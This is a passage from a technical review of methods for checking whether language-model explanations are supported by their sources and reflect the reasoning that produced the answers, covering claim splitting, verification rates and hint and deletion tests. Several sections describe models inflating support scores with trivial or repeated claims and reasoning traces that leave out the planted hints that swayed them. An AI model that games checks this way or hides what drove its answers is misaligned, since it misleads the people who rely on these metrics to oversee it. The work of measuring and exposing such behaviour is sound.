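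*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) uses both forms. Its checker receives the atomic claim together with its decontextualized version, but judges only the atomic claim. In the promotion example, the longer version would identify who "she" is, but the joining date would no longer count towards the verdict. This method changed about 17 percent of the verdicts, nearly all of them from unsupported to supported. That fits the idea that checkers had been rejecting good claims because of the information around them, but some of the new verdicts may be wrong, since Wanner and colleagues also describe added context masking errors.

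A newer method keeps the context but scores it separately. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, represent a fact as a core of subject, relation and object, to which they attach *qualifiers* such as a time, a place or a cause. The checker sees the whole fact and marks the parts that are wrong. The core and each qualifier then count as one unit apiece. The sentence about the night ward would become

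(clinic, closed, night ward), time: 2021, cause: budget cuts

and score 2/3, because the context supports the core and the date but not the cause. Treating the sentence as a single claim would give 0/1, and the split used earlier in this report gave 1/2.

On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, which uses three-part facts without qualifiers. When Liu, Thoma and Rettinger scored each fact as a whole, including its qualifiers, the difference grew to 9.2 points. TriQua also counts repeated units only once, and the difference was 8.5 points without this step. TriQua's advantage is small, and the test suits it because the human scores were also shares of atomic facts.

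### When splitting helps the checker

Researchers usually split a text because they assume small claims are easier to judge. Hu and colleagues tested this by asking checkers whether evidence supported a whole text, with and without first splitting it using one of three prompts. For single sentences from Wikipedia, the checker MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 80 percent without splitting and between 71 and 77 percent with it. AlignScore, a much weaker checker, improved from 55 to 57 percent with the FActScore prompt. On longer answers by ChatGPT, two of the three prompts raised MiniCheck's accuracy by about two points, while the FActScore prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 65 to 58 percent.

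They explain these results as a trade-off. Let A(k) be the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k, with kₒ for the original text and k_d for the smaller claims. Looking up evidence once goes wrong with probability eᵣ, and splitting followed by many searches goes wrong with probability E. The gain from splitting is then

A(k_d)(1 − E) − A(kₒ)(1 − eᵣ)

Suppose, for illustration, that eᵣ is 0.05 and E is 0.15. A weak checker that is right 60 percent of the time on whole texts and 80 percent on small claims gains 11 points (0.80 × 0.85 − 0.60 × 0.95). A strong checker whose accuracy rises from 90 to 94 percent loses about 6 points. Hu and colleagues did not measure the error rates, so the formula explains the pattern but does not predict its size.

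Another experiment varied the length of the text and the number of claims. For one-sentence texts, a combined measure of accuracy (F1) fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims, then fell to 0.62 with nine. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also found that checkers do not perform best on fully atomic claims. Poor splits cause some of the loss in accuracy. When Hu and colleagues had a model review and repair the splits made with the FActScore prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the longer answers rose from 58 to 67 percent.

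Groundedness checks often need no search because the context is already supplied. This removes one source of error, but splitting claims can still do harm. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that when each claim came with its document, splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and gave mixed results for specialized checkers, at two to four times the cost. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger also supplied the evidence when they tested claims collected by Seo and colleagues. Their larger model had an F1 of 86.2 when it judged each claim whole and 85.9 with TriQua, while a smaller model dropped from 87.6 to 83.5. TriQua rejects a whole claim if any part fails, so wrongly rejecting one part is enough to reject a claim that the evidence supports.

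*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim improved performance only when each part came with its own evidence. Repeating the whole claim's evidence for every part didn't help and could make results worse. So when a context is too long to show in full, researchers should select passages for each claim separately.

These experiments measured verdicts on whole texts, which a checker can give without splitting them. Calculating a verification rate requires separate claims, so the results are useful for deciding how large each claim should be. For reasoning, they suggest dividing a long trace into its steps but splitting a short step only if it makes more than one assertion. This is an inference from experiments on ordinary text, but it agrees with Jacovi and colleagues' finding that a model judged reasoning chains more accurately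 step by step than all at once.

### Raising the rate with easy claims

A model can raise its verification rate without supporting anything that it had previously made up. Counting only claims about the source, the explanation about Mara Lind scored 2/4. If the model adds "She became head nurse in 2019", the score becomes 3/5. The sentence is true and comes straight from the context, but it has no bearing on how long she had worked there when the ward closed. With n such additions the rate is

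(2 + n) ÷ (4 + n)

so 16 of them would bring it to 90 percent, with Bergen and the budget cuts still in the text. A three-sentence context does not contain that many separate facts, but the model could repeat the same ones in other words.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that obvious or repetitive statements can raise a model's FActScore. They tuned one version of the language model Mistral to write biographies full of obvious statements, and another to repeat easy facts. The ordinary model scored 54 percent, the version that stated the obvious 83 percent, and the repetitive one 78 percent. GPT-2, a very weak model, reached 82 percent with obvious statements. In another test, they made about half of the supported facts in a biography false and then added easy sentences. With enough of these sentences, the altered biography scored higher than the original.

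Their filter, Core, selects which claims should count before the checker judges them. It starts from statements that would be true of almost any subject, such as "Lind is a person" or "Lind exists". The weight of a claim c is

w(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h)

where h ranges over those statements and a trained model estimates the probability. A claim that follows from one of them has a probability near 1 and a weight near zero, and in practice the filter drops it. From the remaining claims, Core chooses the set with the greatest total weight in which no claim entails another. It also requires a minimum share of the chosen claims to follow from the sentences they came from, which guards against a careless splitter.

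With Core, the ordinary model's score fell only from 54 to 50 percent, while the model that stated the obvious fell from 83 to 36 percent, the repetitive one from 78 to 22 percent, and GPT-2 from 82 to below 1 percent. The filter lowered the ordinary model's score more on medical questions, from 83 to 71 percent, so filtered and unfiltered scores should not be compared. *DnDScore* applied Core to biographies that several methods had split into claims, and each method was left with 19 to 25 claims on average. Most scores changed by no more than two percentage points, which suggests that duplicates have little effect on the score when nobody is trying to inflate it.

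Core would not remove the promotion from the explanation about Mara Lind, because the claim is specific and no other claim entails it. Jiang and colleagues allow for an extra test of whether a sentence is relevant, but a lenient judge might accept anything about her career as relevant. An information-gain measure like ReCEval's would suit this example better, since it would give the promotion little or no credit.

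Core can also remove valid deductions when it is used on reasoning. Suppose a model writes, "The clinic closed its night ward in 2021, so it had a night ward before then." The first part entails the second, so Core would keep only one of them, probably the first because it is more surprising. In a biography this only removes repetition, but in an argument it could reduce a chain of such deductions to its first premise. It seems safer to apply Core only to statements about the source, not to inferences.

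### "Because", "if" and "therefore"

Splitting can also remove the connection between two statements. Hu and colleagues give the example of a sentence asserting that France cancelled visas and deported people *due to* Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The split kept the cancellations and deportations but lost the reason. Measuring coverage should reveal this loss if the connection counts as a separate detail.

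The connection between two claims may be the only thing wrong with an explanation, and splitting can remove it. Suppose the context about Mara Lind also mentioned that the clinic had cut its budget in 2018. A splitter could turn "The clinic closed its night ward in 2021 because of budget cuts" into one claim about the closure and another about the cuts. Both would pass, although nothing in the context connects them. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a benchmark around this weakness in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They rearranged true statements into misleading stories and found that these could mislead both evaluators that check each fact separately and evaluators that judge the text as a whole.

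The word "if" causes the opposite mistake. From "If Lind had joined in 2019, she would have worked there for two years", a splitter could wrongly extract "Lind joined in 2019". The context contradicts that claim, but the original sentence doesn't state it. The entailment criterion rules out such a claim, so a conditional sentence should stay whole.

"Therefore" needs different treatment because it marks a step from some statements to another. The conclusion can be a separate claim as long as the checker still has its premises. Recording which steps the conclusion depends on, as Revalor and colleagues do, preserves the connection. TriQua can attach a cause to a fact as a qualifier, but qualifiers can modify only the fact's core, not each other. If a cause has its own cause, the splitter has to write a second fact, and the checker judges the two separately.

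Most of this advice extends findings about biographies and factual answers to reasoning, where there are few direct tests. Hover, a set of claims that require several connected facts, provides one hint. TriQua did better than VeriScore overall, but VeriScore, which keeps claims as full sentences, did better on Hover with both models (83.6 against 82.8, and 83.4 against 79.6). Liu, Thoma and Rettinger suggest that whole sentences preserve the wording that connects the facts. Judging the claims without splitting them did better still.

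### Reasoning about video and audio

Wan and colleagues study reasoning directly, using models that cite segments of video and audio. But their score covers only the observations in an argument, not the "therefore" sentences.

After splitting, every atomic fact inherits all the citations of its sentence. The checker tests whether those citations together support the fact (*recall*) and which of them the fact needs (*precision*). Suppose a sentence has two facts and two citations, one for each fact. Each fact inherits both citations but needs only one, so precision is 2/4 even though the model cited everything correctly. Recall is 100 percent, so citation quality, which Wan and colleagues calculate as the harmonic mean of the two, is 67 percent. The same statements in two separate sentences would get 100 percent. The splitter could avoid this penalty by passing on only the citations that belong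 to each fact, but it would have to identify them.

Even so, checking fact by fact matched human judgement better than the alternatives. Over 80 responses from four models, the combined score for citation quality and coverage correlated at 0.86 with scores calculated from human labels. Asking a judge model for one overall grade gave a correlation of 0.35, and asking it to grade each sentence gave 0.58. However, agreement was 0.97 for the share of checkable sentences with a citation, but only 0.65 for precision and 0.59 for recall, so the method is much better at detecting missing citations than at judging the quality of existing ones.

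Wan and colleagues also tried having a model add citations to a finished answer, sentence by sentence where necessary. On WorldSense, where most questions are about recognizing what happens in a clip, this raised the combined score of Gemini-3-Flash from 64 to 69. On Video-MMMU, which requires more reasoning, it lowered the score from 57 to 44. In the answers they read, the method tended to attach abstract reasoning steps to arbitrary segments of the video.

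## Measured support rates and their relation to correct answers

Researchers can measure how much of an explanation its source supports and whether better-supported explanations come with more correct answers. The studies below used different sources, units and checkers, so their support rates are not comparable. Most of the models tested are also well behind the best current ones. Comparisons within a study, such as between accuracy at high and low support, are more informative than the rates.

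### Support and truth in biomedical hypotheses

*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces TruthHypo, a test in which a model guesses how two biomedical entities, such as a chemical and a gene, are related. The test was built from 2,024 pairs. For a chemical and a gene, the possible answers are a positive correlation, a negative correlation and no relation. The relations come from papers newer than the models' training data, so a model has to reason from what was known earlier.

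The same study introduces KnowHD, a checker for the model's reasoning. A language model splits the hypothesis and the reasoning behind it into atomic claims. For each claim, KnowHD searches for pre-2023 evidence in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities. A language model then judges whether the evidence fully supports the claim, and the score is the share of claims that are fully supported.

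Xiong and colleagues published these scores for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In some runs it had only the question to go on, and in others it also received graph links, papers or both. These are the scores for its hypotheses about chemicals and genes:

| What the model received | Checked against the graph | Checked against papers | Checked against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 45% | 67% | 74% |
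| Graph links | 50% | 51% | 73% |
| Papers | 47% | 76% | 83% |
| Both | 51% | 65% | 79% |

In the bottom row, the same reasoning scores 51, 65 or 79 percent depending on the source it is checked against. In the top row, the model had no context, yet 74 percent of its claims passed because KnowHD found papers and links that agreed with them. As in REVEAL, the rate measures agreement with outside evidence, not with the model's input.

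Better-supported hypotheses were more often correct. When GPT-4o-mini received both papers and links, 61 percent of its chemical–gene hypotheses were correct, compared with 73 percent of those with a support score above 80 percent.

Some of the difference may arise because researchers have written more about some genes than about others, which gives a checker more evidence to find and may also make the right relation easier to guess. Comparing several hypotheses about the same pair removes this problem. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five hypotheses for each pair and kept the one with the highest score. When the model was given papers and links, this raised average accuracy over all three kinds of pair to 63.4 percent, from 59.9 percent in the main test. When it was given neither, choosing its most common answer worked better (61.9 percent) than choosing the best-supported one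 (59.8 percent).

Xiong and colleagues also tested open-ended hypotheses, which have no fixed list of answers. Two experts compared 54 pairs and picked the hypothesis in each that seemed more likely to be true. Support averaged 84 percent for one hypothesis in each pair and 41 percent for the other, but the experts picked the better-supported one only 59 percent of the time. The reported p-value of 0.027 matches a one-sided test on 108 independent judgements, but both experts judged the same 54 pairs and agreed on 80 percent of them. With 54 judgements, the same 59 percent rate would give a p-value of about 0.09, so this result is much weaker evidence than the test with known answers.

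### Failed checks as warnings

Another way to use the check is as an alarm. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking the records of agents that use tools, sorts responses by whether the answer is correct and whether the trace is grounded. It treats an ungrounded trace as a sign of a wrong answer. Two numbers describe how good such a warning is:

- precision = wrong answers with ungrounded traces ÷ all ungrounded traces
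- recall = wrong answers with ungrounded traces ÷ all wrong answers

An alarm that flagged responses at random would, on average, have a precision equal to the overall share of wrong answers and a recall equal to the share of responses it flagged.

The same two numbers can describe VeriCoT, a checker that Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) present in *VERICOT*. VeriCoT translates each reasoning step into formal logic, and a solver tests whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, a language model tries to find a premise in the context or in common sense that would make it follow. In one example, a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent, and the question is about Charlie, born in 2005. The step "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" doesn't follow from these facts alone, so VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus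 the year of birth, and labels it as common sense.

VeriCoT passes a chain only if every step follows, so it tests the whole chain and measures validity as well as groundedness. It can pass steps that a check against the context alone would reject, because it also counts common-sense premises as support. The language model can also wrongly attribute a premise to the context. Feng and colleagues had a judge model review the premises, and it rated 87 to 96 percent of those attributed to the context as supported by it, depending on the dataset.

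VeriCoT was run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter has small collections of made-up facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with paper abstracts, and SARA has questions about tax law. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct if passed | Correct if failed | Precision of the warning | Recall of the warning |
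|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45% | 94% | 61% | 39% | 89% |
| BioASQ | 25% | 84% | 80% | 20% | 78% |
| SARA | 15% | 87% | 79% | 21% | 90% |

Feng and colleagues call passing a strong predictor of a correct answer. That is fair for ProofWriter, where 39 percent of failing chains led to a wrong answer, compared with 6 percent of passing ones. On BioASQ the figures are 20 and 16 percent, so failing the check barely predicts a wrong answer. Recall on SARA is high, but 85 percent of all chains fail there, and flagging 85 percent of chains at random would catch about 85 percent of the wrong answers.

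The questions probably explain much of the difference. A model cannot answer a ProofWriter question from memory, because the facts are made up, so a bad step is likely to lead to a wrong answer. With a biomedical question, the model may already know the answer and get it right even when its steps are bad. A chain also fails if VeriCoT cannot translate a step, even a sound one, and ordinary biomedical or legal prose is presumably harder to translate than ProofWriter's simple rules.

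Feng and colleagues then showed the model its failed steps and asked it to revise its reasoning. The share of chains that passed rose by 15 points on ProofWriter, 8 on BioASQ and 10 on SARA. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rose by 0.6 on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA. Revision mostly improved the model's justifications and had little effect on how often its answers were right.

Results from mathematics suggest that a check can also become less informative as problems get harder. Puduppully and Iyer (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models only on valid solutions to artificial school-maths problems, for which a program can check every step. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid traces nearly always went together. On the hardest problems, which went beyond the training data, 31.6 percent of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than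 half of these traces had correct arithmetic and form but included a step that depended on the wrong quantities. The experiment tested validity, not groundedness, but a verification rate could have the same problem if a trace combined supported facts incorrectly.

### Accurate explanations that leave something out

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, found no significant correlation between hallucination and accuracy. They studied a language model's explanations of another program's behaviour. In their main test, a simulated medic and engineer search rooms for victims. GPT-4 explains why one of them made its latest move, then uses that explanation to predict the next move. An expert judged 20 samples per condition by hand.

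The correlation may have been missing because a cautious, vague explanation gives a checker little to reject. When GPT-4 had no information about how the agent usually behaved, it tended to be cautious. It sometimes hallucinated less than when it saw a record of earlier moves, but its explanations and predictions were less accurate.

In another condition, GPT-4 based its explanations on the rules behind the agent's current move, taken from a decision tree that imitated the agent. These explanations contained far fewer hallucinations than the others. In 20 samples where one type of agent was about to complete a task, the explanations were correct about its strategy and goal every time, but GPT-4 predicted the next move correctly in only 8. This was because the rules concerned the task that was ending and contained little about what would follow.

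A modest correlation could easily go undetected in samples this small. Predicting another program's next move is also a different task from answering a question about a document, so the result does not contradict the findings on TruthHypo or ProofWriter. It shows that a lack of errors is a poor guide when an explanation leaves out the information that matters.

In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, to recommend the next step in 40 real cases from children's urology and explain why. Two physicians judged 52 percent of the 305 segments of its reasoning correct, 24 percent incorrect and 23 percent uncertain, a label that included vague and partly true statements.

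One patient had come for a follow-up after an episode of testicular pain. He had a mild varicocele (enlarged veins near the testicle) and a narrowed urinary opening. The physicians accepted the trace's description of the course of the pain and its statement that a varicocele can cause a dull ache. They rejected its recommendation of reassurance with no further imaging or surgical referral. They thought the patient needed a yearly ultrasound to track the size of the testicle, and that the narrowed opening called for an assessment of his urine flow and possibly an operation.

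A checker that only compared the stated facts with the patient's record would pass much of this trace. The mistake came from what the model left out and from the step between its observations and its advice. Pham and colleagues tell one of their judge models to count missing information as an error if the context contained it, which is one way to catch omissions that a verification rate doesn't measure.

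Kohli and colleagues instead test whether each segment can be traced back to the case through earlier segments. In this example, their method accepted the two early observations and rejected the recommendation. But over the whole set, it agreed only loosely with the physicians. The best version accepted 52 percent of the segments that the physicians considered correct and rejected 64 percent of the rest. By these figures, the physicians considered about 62 percent of the accepted segments correct, compared with 52 percent of all segments.

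Language models judged the segments much too favourably when asked to assess each one directly. Qwen3-30B's published error rates imply that it would have approved 96 percent of all segments. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, accepted 90 percent of the correct segments but rejected only 41 percent of the others. A high support rate in this setting could therefore easily result from a lenient judge.

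A model can also report the context accurately and still accept a false statement from the user. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) tested sixteen configurations of open models on questions about neighbourhoods in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi. Each model received a short brief of statistics. Perez split the final answers, not the traces, into atomic claims, and labelled each claim by its source (the brief or outside knowledge) and by whether it was correct. In one example, the brief on Paris lists 79 restaurants and does not mention public transport, so "over 90 restaurants" misreads the brief and "three metro stations" is invented. The judge, Claude Fable 5.1, agreed with a human annotator on 85 percent of 2,203 claims.

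The last question about each city contained a false premise. For example, the user praised the Paris location as one of the city's calmer, less dense areas, although the brief gave its density as about 26,800 residents per square kilometre. Models' resistance to such premises varied more by family and generation than by size, and it was partly independent of how accurately they read the brief. A model that does well on straightforward questions may therefore still abandon the same facts when the user contradicts them.

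### Right answers with unsupported reasoning

Correct answers can also come with a lot of unsupported reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) trained six open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on the long articles and stories behind QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions. The models then had to answer the questions from memory, with only the text's title and author as a reminder. Atmakuru and Goyal took 200 reasoning traces per model that had led to the right answer, and GPT-4.1-mini labelled every sentence as hallucinated or not.

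Depending on the model, 44 to 55 percent of the sentences contained a false fact. The traces averaged two or three sentences, so each right answer came with an average of 1.0 to 1.6 false sentences. Multiple-choice questions make it easier to answer correctly despite such errors, since a model can get a scene wrong and still pick the best option.

The models could not see the texts when they answered, so these figures do not measure groundedness in the input. They also do not show whether support is related to correctness, because Atmakuru and Goyal labeled only traces that led to correct answers. Traces that led to wrong answers could have contained even more false sentences.

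On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, 27 to 46 percent of the sentences contained a factual error. Traces on these questions often include false suggestions that are later withdrawn, so these figures may overstate how much of the final argument was false.

### Showing the scores to users

People may not notice unsupported statements without help. Zhang and colleagues showed 29 participants explanations of the medic's and engineer's moves and asked them to mark mistakes. The mistakes they marked were not significantly related to the actual mistakes. However, the estimate is very uncertain, with an odds ratio of 1.6 and a 95 percent interval, calculated from the published standard error, of about 0.3 to 10. The result is therefore also consistent with people noticing many of the mistakes.

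*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether automatic scores could help people who cannot see the source, such as blind people who ask a model about a photograph. The study used three models that read images (LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o) and mainly examined explanations that the models wrote after answering. The first score, *visual fidelity*, is a verification rate for images. GPT-4o turns each visual detail in the explanation into a yes-or-no question and answers the questions from the image. The score is the share of answers that are "yes".

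The second score, *contrastiveness*, measures how well the explanation rules out the other possible answers. After hiding any mention of the answers in the explanation, a model trained on entailment estimates how strongly the explanation supports each option. The score is

P(explanation entails the chosen answer) ÷ sum of P(explanation entails each option)

In one example, a model answers "noon" for a photo of a building with a clock, when the right answer is "afternoon". Its explanation mentions the clock but not the time on it, and describes made-up shadows that show the sun at its peak. Half of the visual details match the photo, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation supports "noon" with a probability of 0.98 but also "afternoon" with 0.72, which gives a contrastiveness of 0.57.

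Visual fidelity was higher for right answers than for wrong ones in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and significantly so in seven. The average difference was modest, at 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for contrastiveness and 0.16 for the product of the two scores. The product did worst on GPT-4o's answers to questions from blind and partially sighted people, where it was lower for right answers than for wrong ones. He and colleagues attribute poor results on this dataset mainly to its answer key, which marks some valid answers as wrong.

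Neither score is a probability that the answer is right. Visual fidelity was especially misleading on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard questions from many academic subjects. Read as a probability, it would have been off by about 50 percentage points on average, probably because the models described the images well enough but could not solve the problems.

Even so, the scores helped people judge answers. Participants saw a question, an answer and an explanation, but not the image, and said whether the answer was right, wrong or impossible to judge. Each version of the study had 30 participants and 300 judgements per dataset. On everyday photographs, showing the product of the two scores raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing the explanation alone, excluding cases that participants called impossible to judge. The rate at which they believed wrong answers fell by 15.4 points.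 Showing visual fidelity alone lowered that rate by only a few points, so most of the reduction came from combining it with a test of whether the explanation singled out one answer.

Participants did about equally well when the same number had a different label, such as "AI confidence". For visual fidelity, a list of which details passed and which failed the check worked at least as well as a number. A list also lets users see whether a failed detail matters to the answer.

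The same study comes closest to measuring groundedness, informativeness and faithfulness on the same explanations. Besides visual fidelity, it reports REV's measure of informativeness, which averaged only 0.004 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A third measure, whether a second model can work out the answer from the explanation, was 0.10 higher for right answers. This third measure shows how well the explanation supports the answer, but not whether it reflects how the model reached it. Neither this study nor those above tested faithfulness by intervening on the reasoning or the input, so they do not show how the three properties vary together.

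### When a low rate is a useful warning

A low verification rate is most useful as a warning when the answer has to come from the context and depends on the claims that failed. Questions about private documents are a good example, because the model is unlikely to have learned their contents in training. For well-known facts, a low rate is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong, since the model may have learned the answer in training.

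A failed claim is also a stronger warning of a wrong answer if the answer depends on that claim. A wrong joining date for Mara Lind would change the answer, but errors about Bergen or the budget cuts would not. The support rate for only the claims that the answer needs should therefore be a better warning than the rate for the whole explanation, although none of these studies compared the two.

How well low support predicts a wrong answer has to be tested on the model and kind of question at hand. The test is to label a sample of answers as right or wrong and compare the error rates at low and high support. If the error rates are as close as on BioASQ, low support is no reason to doubt the answer, though it may still be a reason to distrust the explanation. If they differ as much as on ProofWriter, reviewing the answers with low support first would save a lot of work. The same sample should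 be used to set the cut-off between high and low support.

A low support rate is a better sign of a bad explanation than a high rate is of a good one, because an explanation can pass every check and still omit the fact that would have changed the answer. A high rate also doesn't show which claims the model relied on. Researchers can test that only by changing the claims or the input.

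## Experiments on whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

Comparing an explanation with its context cannot show what the answer depended on, because neither text records it. For example, the comparison cannot show whether a model worked out the figure of six years for the nurse Mara Lind or copied it from a colleague's note. To find out, researchers change the input or the written steps and run the model again.

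### A decisive hint that the reasoning leaves out

Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie ran an experiment of this kind on six small open models in *Correct but Incomplete*. They used 450 questions, split evenly among school science, arithmetic word problems and yes-or-no questions about facts. Each model answered step by step, both with and without an added "key fact". This was the right answer presented as a user's guess, so it was more a hint than a piece of evidence. Adding it raised every model's accuracy on every set of questions, by 2.6 to 58 percentage points.

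For each of the six models, they then took 30 cases where the model answered wrongly without the guess and correctly with it. Richards read all 180 traces to see whether they mentioned the guess. If a trace didn't, he also judged whether it was logically sound, meaning that its steps were consistent and sufficient to reach the answer. Across the six models, 173 of the 180 traces did not mention the guess (90 to 100 percent, depending on the model), and 87 of those 173 were sound (37 to 59 percent).

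Many of those 87 traces would probably have a high verification rate. In the arithmetic problems, for example, the question contains all the facts, so a checker would find every number in the context and every sum correct. Nothing in the text would show that the model had got the problem wrong when it had to work alone.

Some of the answers may have changed for other reasons. Without the guess, two of the models got only 10 and 17 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, where chance would give about 50. Many of their original answers were probably marked wrong because of their format, which the altered prompt may have happened to fix. A control run with an irrelevant remark in place of the guess would have shown how often this happens. Richards and colleagues say only that sound but incomplete reasoning exists across models and subjects. They do not estimate how common it is without a planted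 hint, and argue that no current method can.

### Hint tests and truncated traces

Researchers have tested models with planted hints since at least 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent. In their reasoning, the models argued for the option they chose and never mentioned the pattern.

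Later models acknowledge hints more often, but not reliably. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning. The gap between DeepSeek-R1's two figures suggests that the result depends a good deal on which hints researchers use and how they count acknowledgements.

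Hints that suggest a wrong answer make the cause of a change clearer. *CRoS* (2026) describes a test that uses only questions the model answers correctly on its own, and adds a hint towards a particular wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to hit on that answer by chance. The score is

switches to the hinted answer where the trace acknowledges the hint's influence ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

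If a model switches its answer 40 times and acknowledges the influence 10 times, it scores 25 percent. The score also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. *CRoS* uses a judge model to decide, while *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) searches traces for expressions such as "hint", "suggested answer" and "the user". A word search can miss an unusual phrasing, and a judge model can misclassify a passing mention as an acknowledgement.

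Barez and colleagues point out that even a high score would not show that the other steps in a trace affected the answer. They also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. This could happen if a hint leads the model to look for a derivation, which then does produce the answer. Such a trace could count as complete under Jia and colleagues' definition, because a reader could predict the answer from it without knowing about the hint. It would still lead the reader to overestimate what the model can do without the hint.

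Lanham and colleagues (2023) edited the trace instead of the question. In their early-answering test, they cut a trace short and made the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same wherever they cut, the missing steps had little influence on it. They also removed steps from inside the trace and inserted mistakes. Richards and colleagues report that models relied heavily on their traces in some settings and ignored them in others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a related test that involves inserting an error and checking whether the model's continuation follows it.

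Cutting a trace short removes computation as well as content, because a model does more processing with every word it writes. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved more problems after writing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. So if the answer changes when the trace is cut short, this does not prove that the model was using the content of the missing sentences.

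### Removing or isolating single sentences

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on up to six kinds of task by editing their reasoning traces one sentence at a time. They first deleted each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from the question and the remaining sentences. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They then showed the model the question with only one sentence of its reasoning. *Sufficiency* is the share of sentences that are enough on their own to reproduce the original answer. The table gives results for seven of the models on two tasks, labeling film reviews as positive or negative and solving school mathematics problems.

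| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Grok-4 (reasoning) | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
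| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

For most of the general-purpose models, removing a sentence from the reasoning rarely changed the answer. On 486 medical questions, Claude Opus changed its answer after 1.7 percent of the deletions. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative, but they call o4-mini's reasoning genuine and attribute the difference to reinforcement learning.

The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. When o4-mini saw a film review and one sentence of its own reasoning, it returned its original label only 1.6 percent of the time. There are only two possible labels, so random guessing would have matched the original about half the time. Most likely, o4-mini usually gave no usable answer in this format, and the scoring counted each failure as a changed answer. This would produce high necessity and low sufficiency, the pattern that Basu and Chakraborty take as the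 mark of genuine reasoning.

Another result has a similar problem. Kimi-K2.5 got between 0 and 3 percent of the reviews right when it had to answer directly, and Basu and Chakraborty conclude that it cannot do the task without writing out its reasoning. But a score near zero on a question with two possible answers also suggests unusable output. They report one such fault on a task of sorting news by topic, where their program had been extracting the wrong words as Claude Opus's answers. Correcting it lowered the measured necessity from 73 to 3.5 percent.

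Low necessity also does not prove that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. Since the question stays in the prompt, a capable model can solve the problem again. GPT-5.4 may recover the right label given almost any sentence because it can read the review. The test measures whether the model needs a sentence when it answers a second time, not whether it used the sentence the first time.

Comparing one model's results on different tasks avoids some of these problems. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews with either one clear cue or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. With conflicting cues, necessity rose from 3 to 35 percent for Claude Opus, from 8 to 28 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18 to 30 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. This makes sense because a sentence matters more when the others don't make the same point. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain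 why each step was necessary made it write more steps, but necessity only rose from 14.1 to 15.4 percent.

### Faithful reasoning that contains mistakes

A trace can also be faithful when its content is wrong. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, had two annotators judge the faithfulness of reasoning by four models on questions about logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. Their instructions count a trace as faithful if it truthfully represents the model's reasoning, "even if some steps contain factual or logical errors". The annotators' verdicts on 1,183 traces were as follows:

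| | Judged faithful | Judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The correlation between correctness and faithfulness is only 0.29. Among traces with wrong answers, 48 percent count as faithful, and among those with right answers, 23 percent count as unfaithful.

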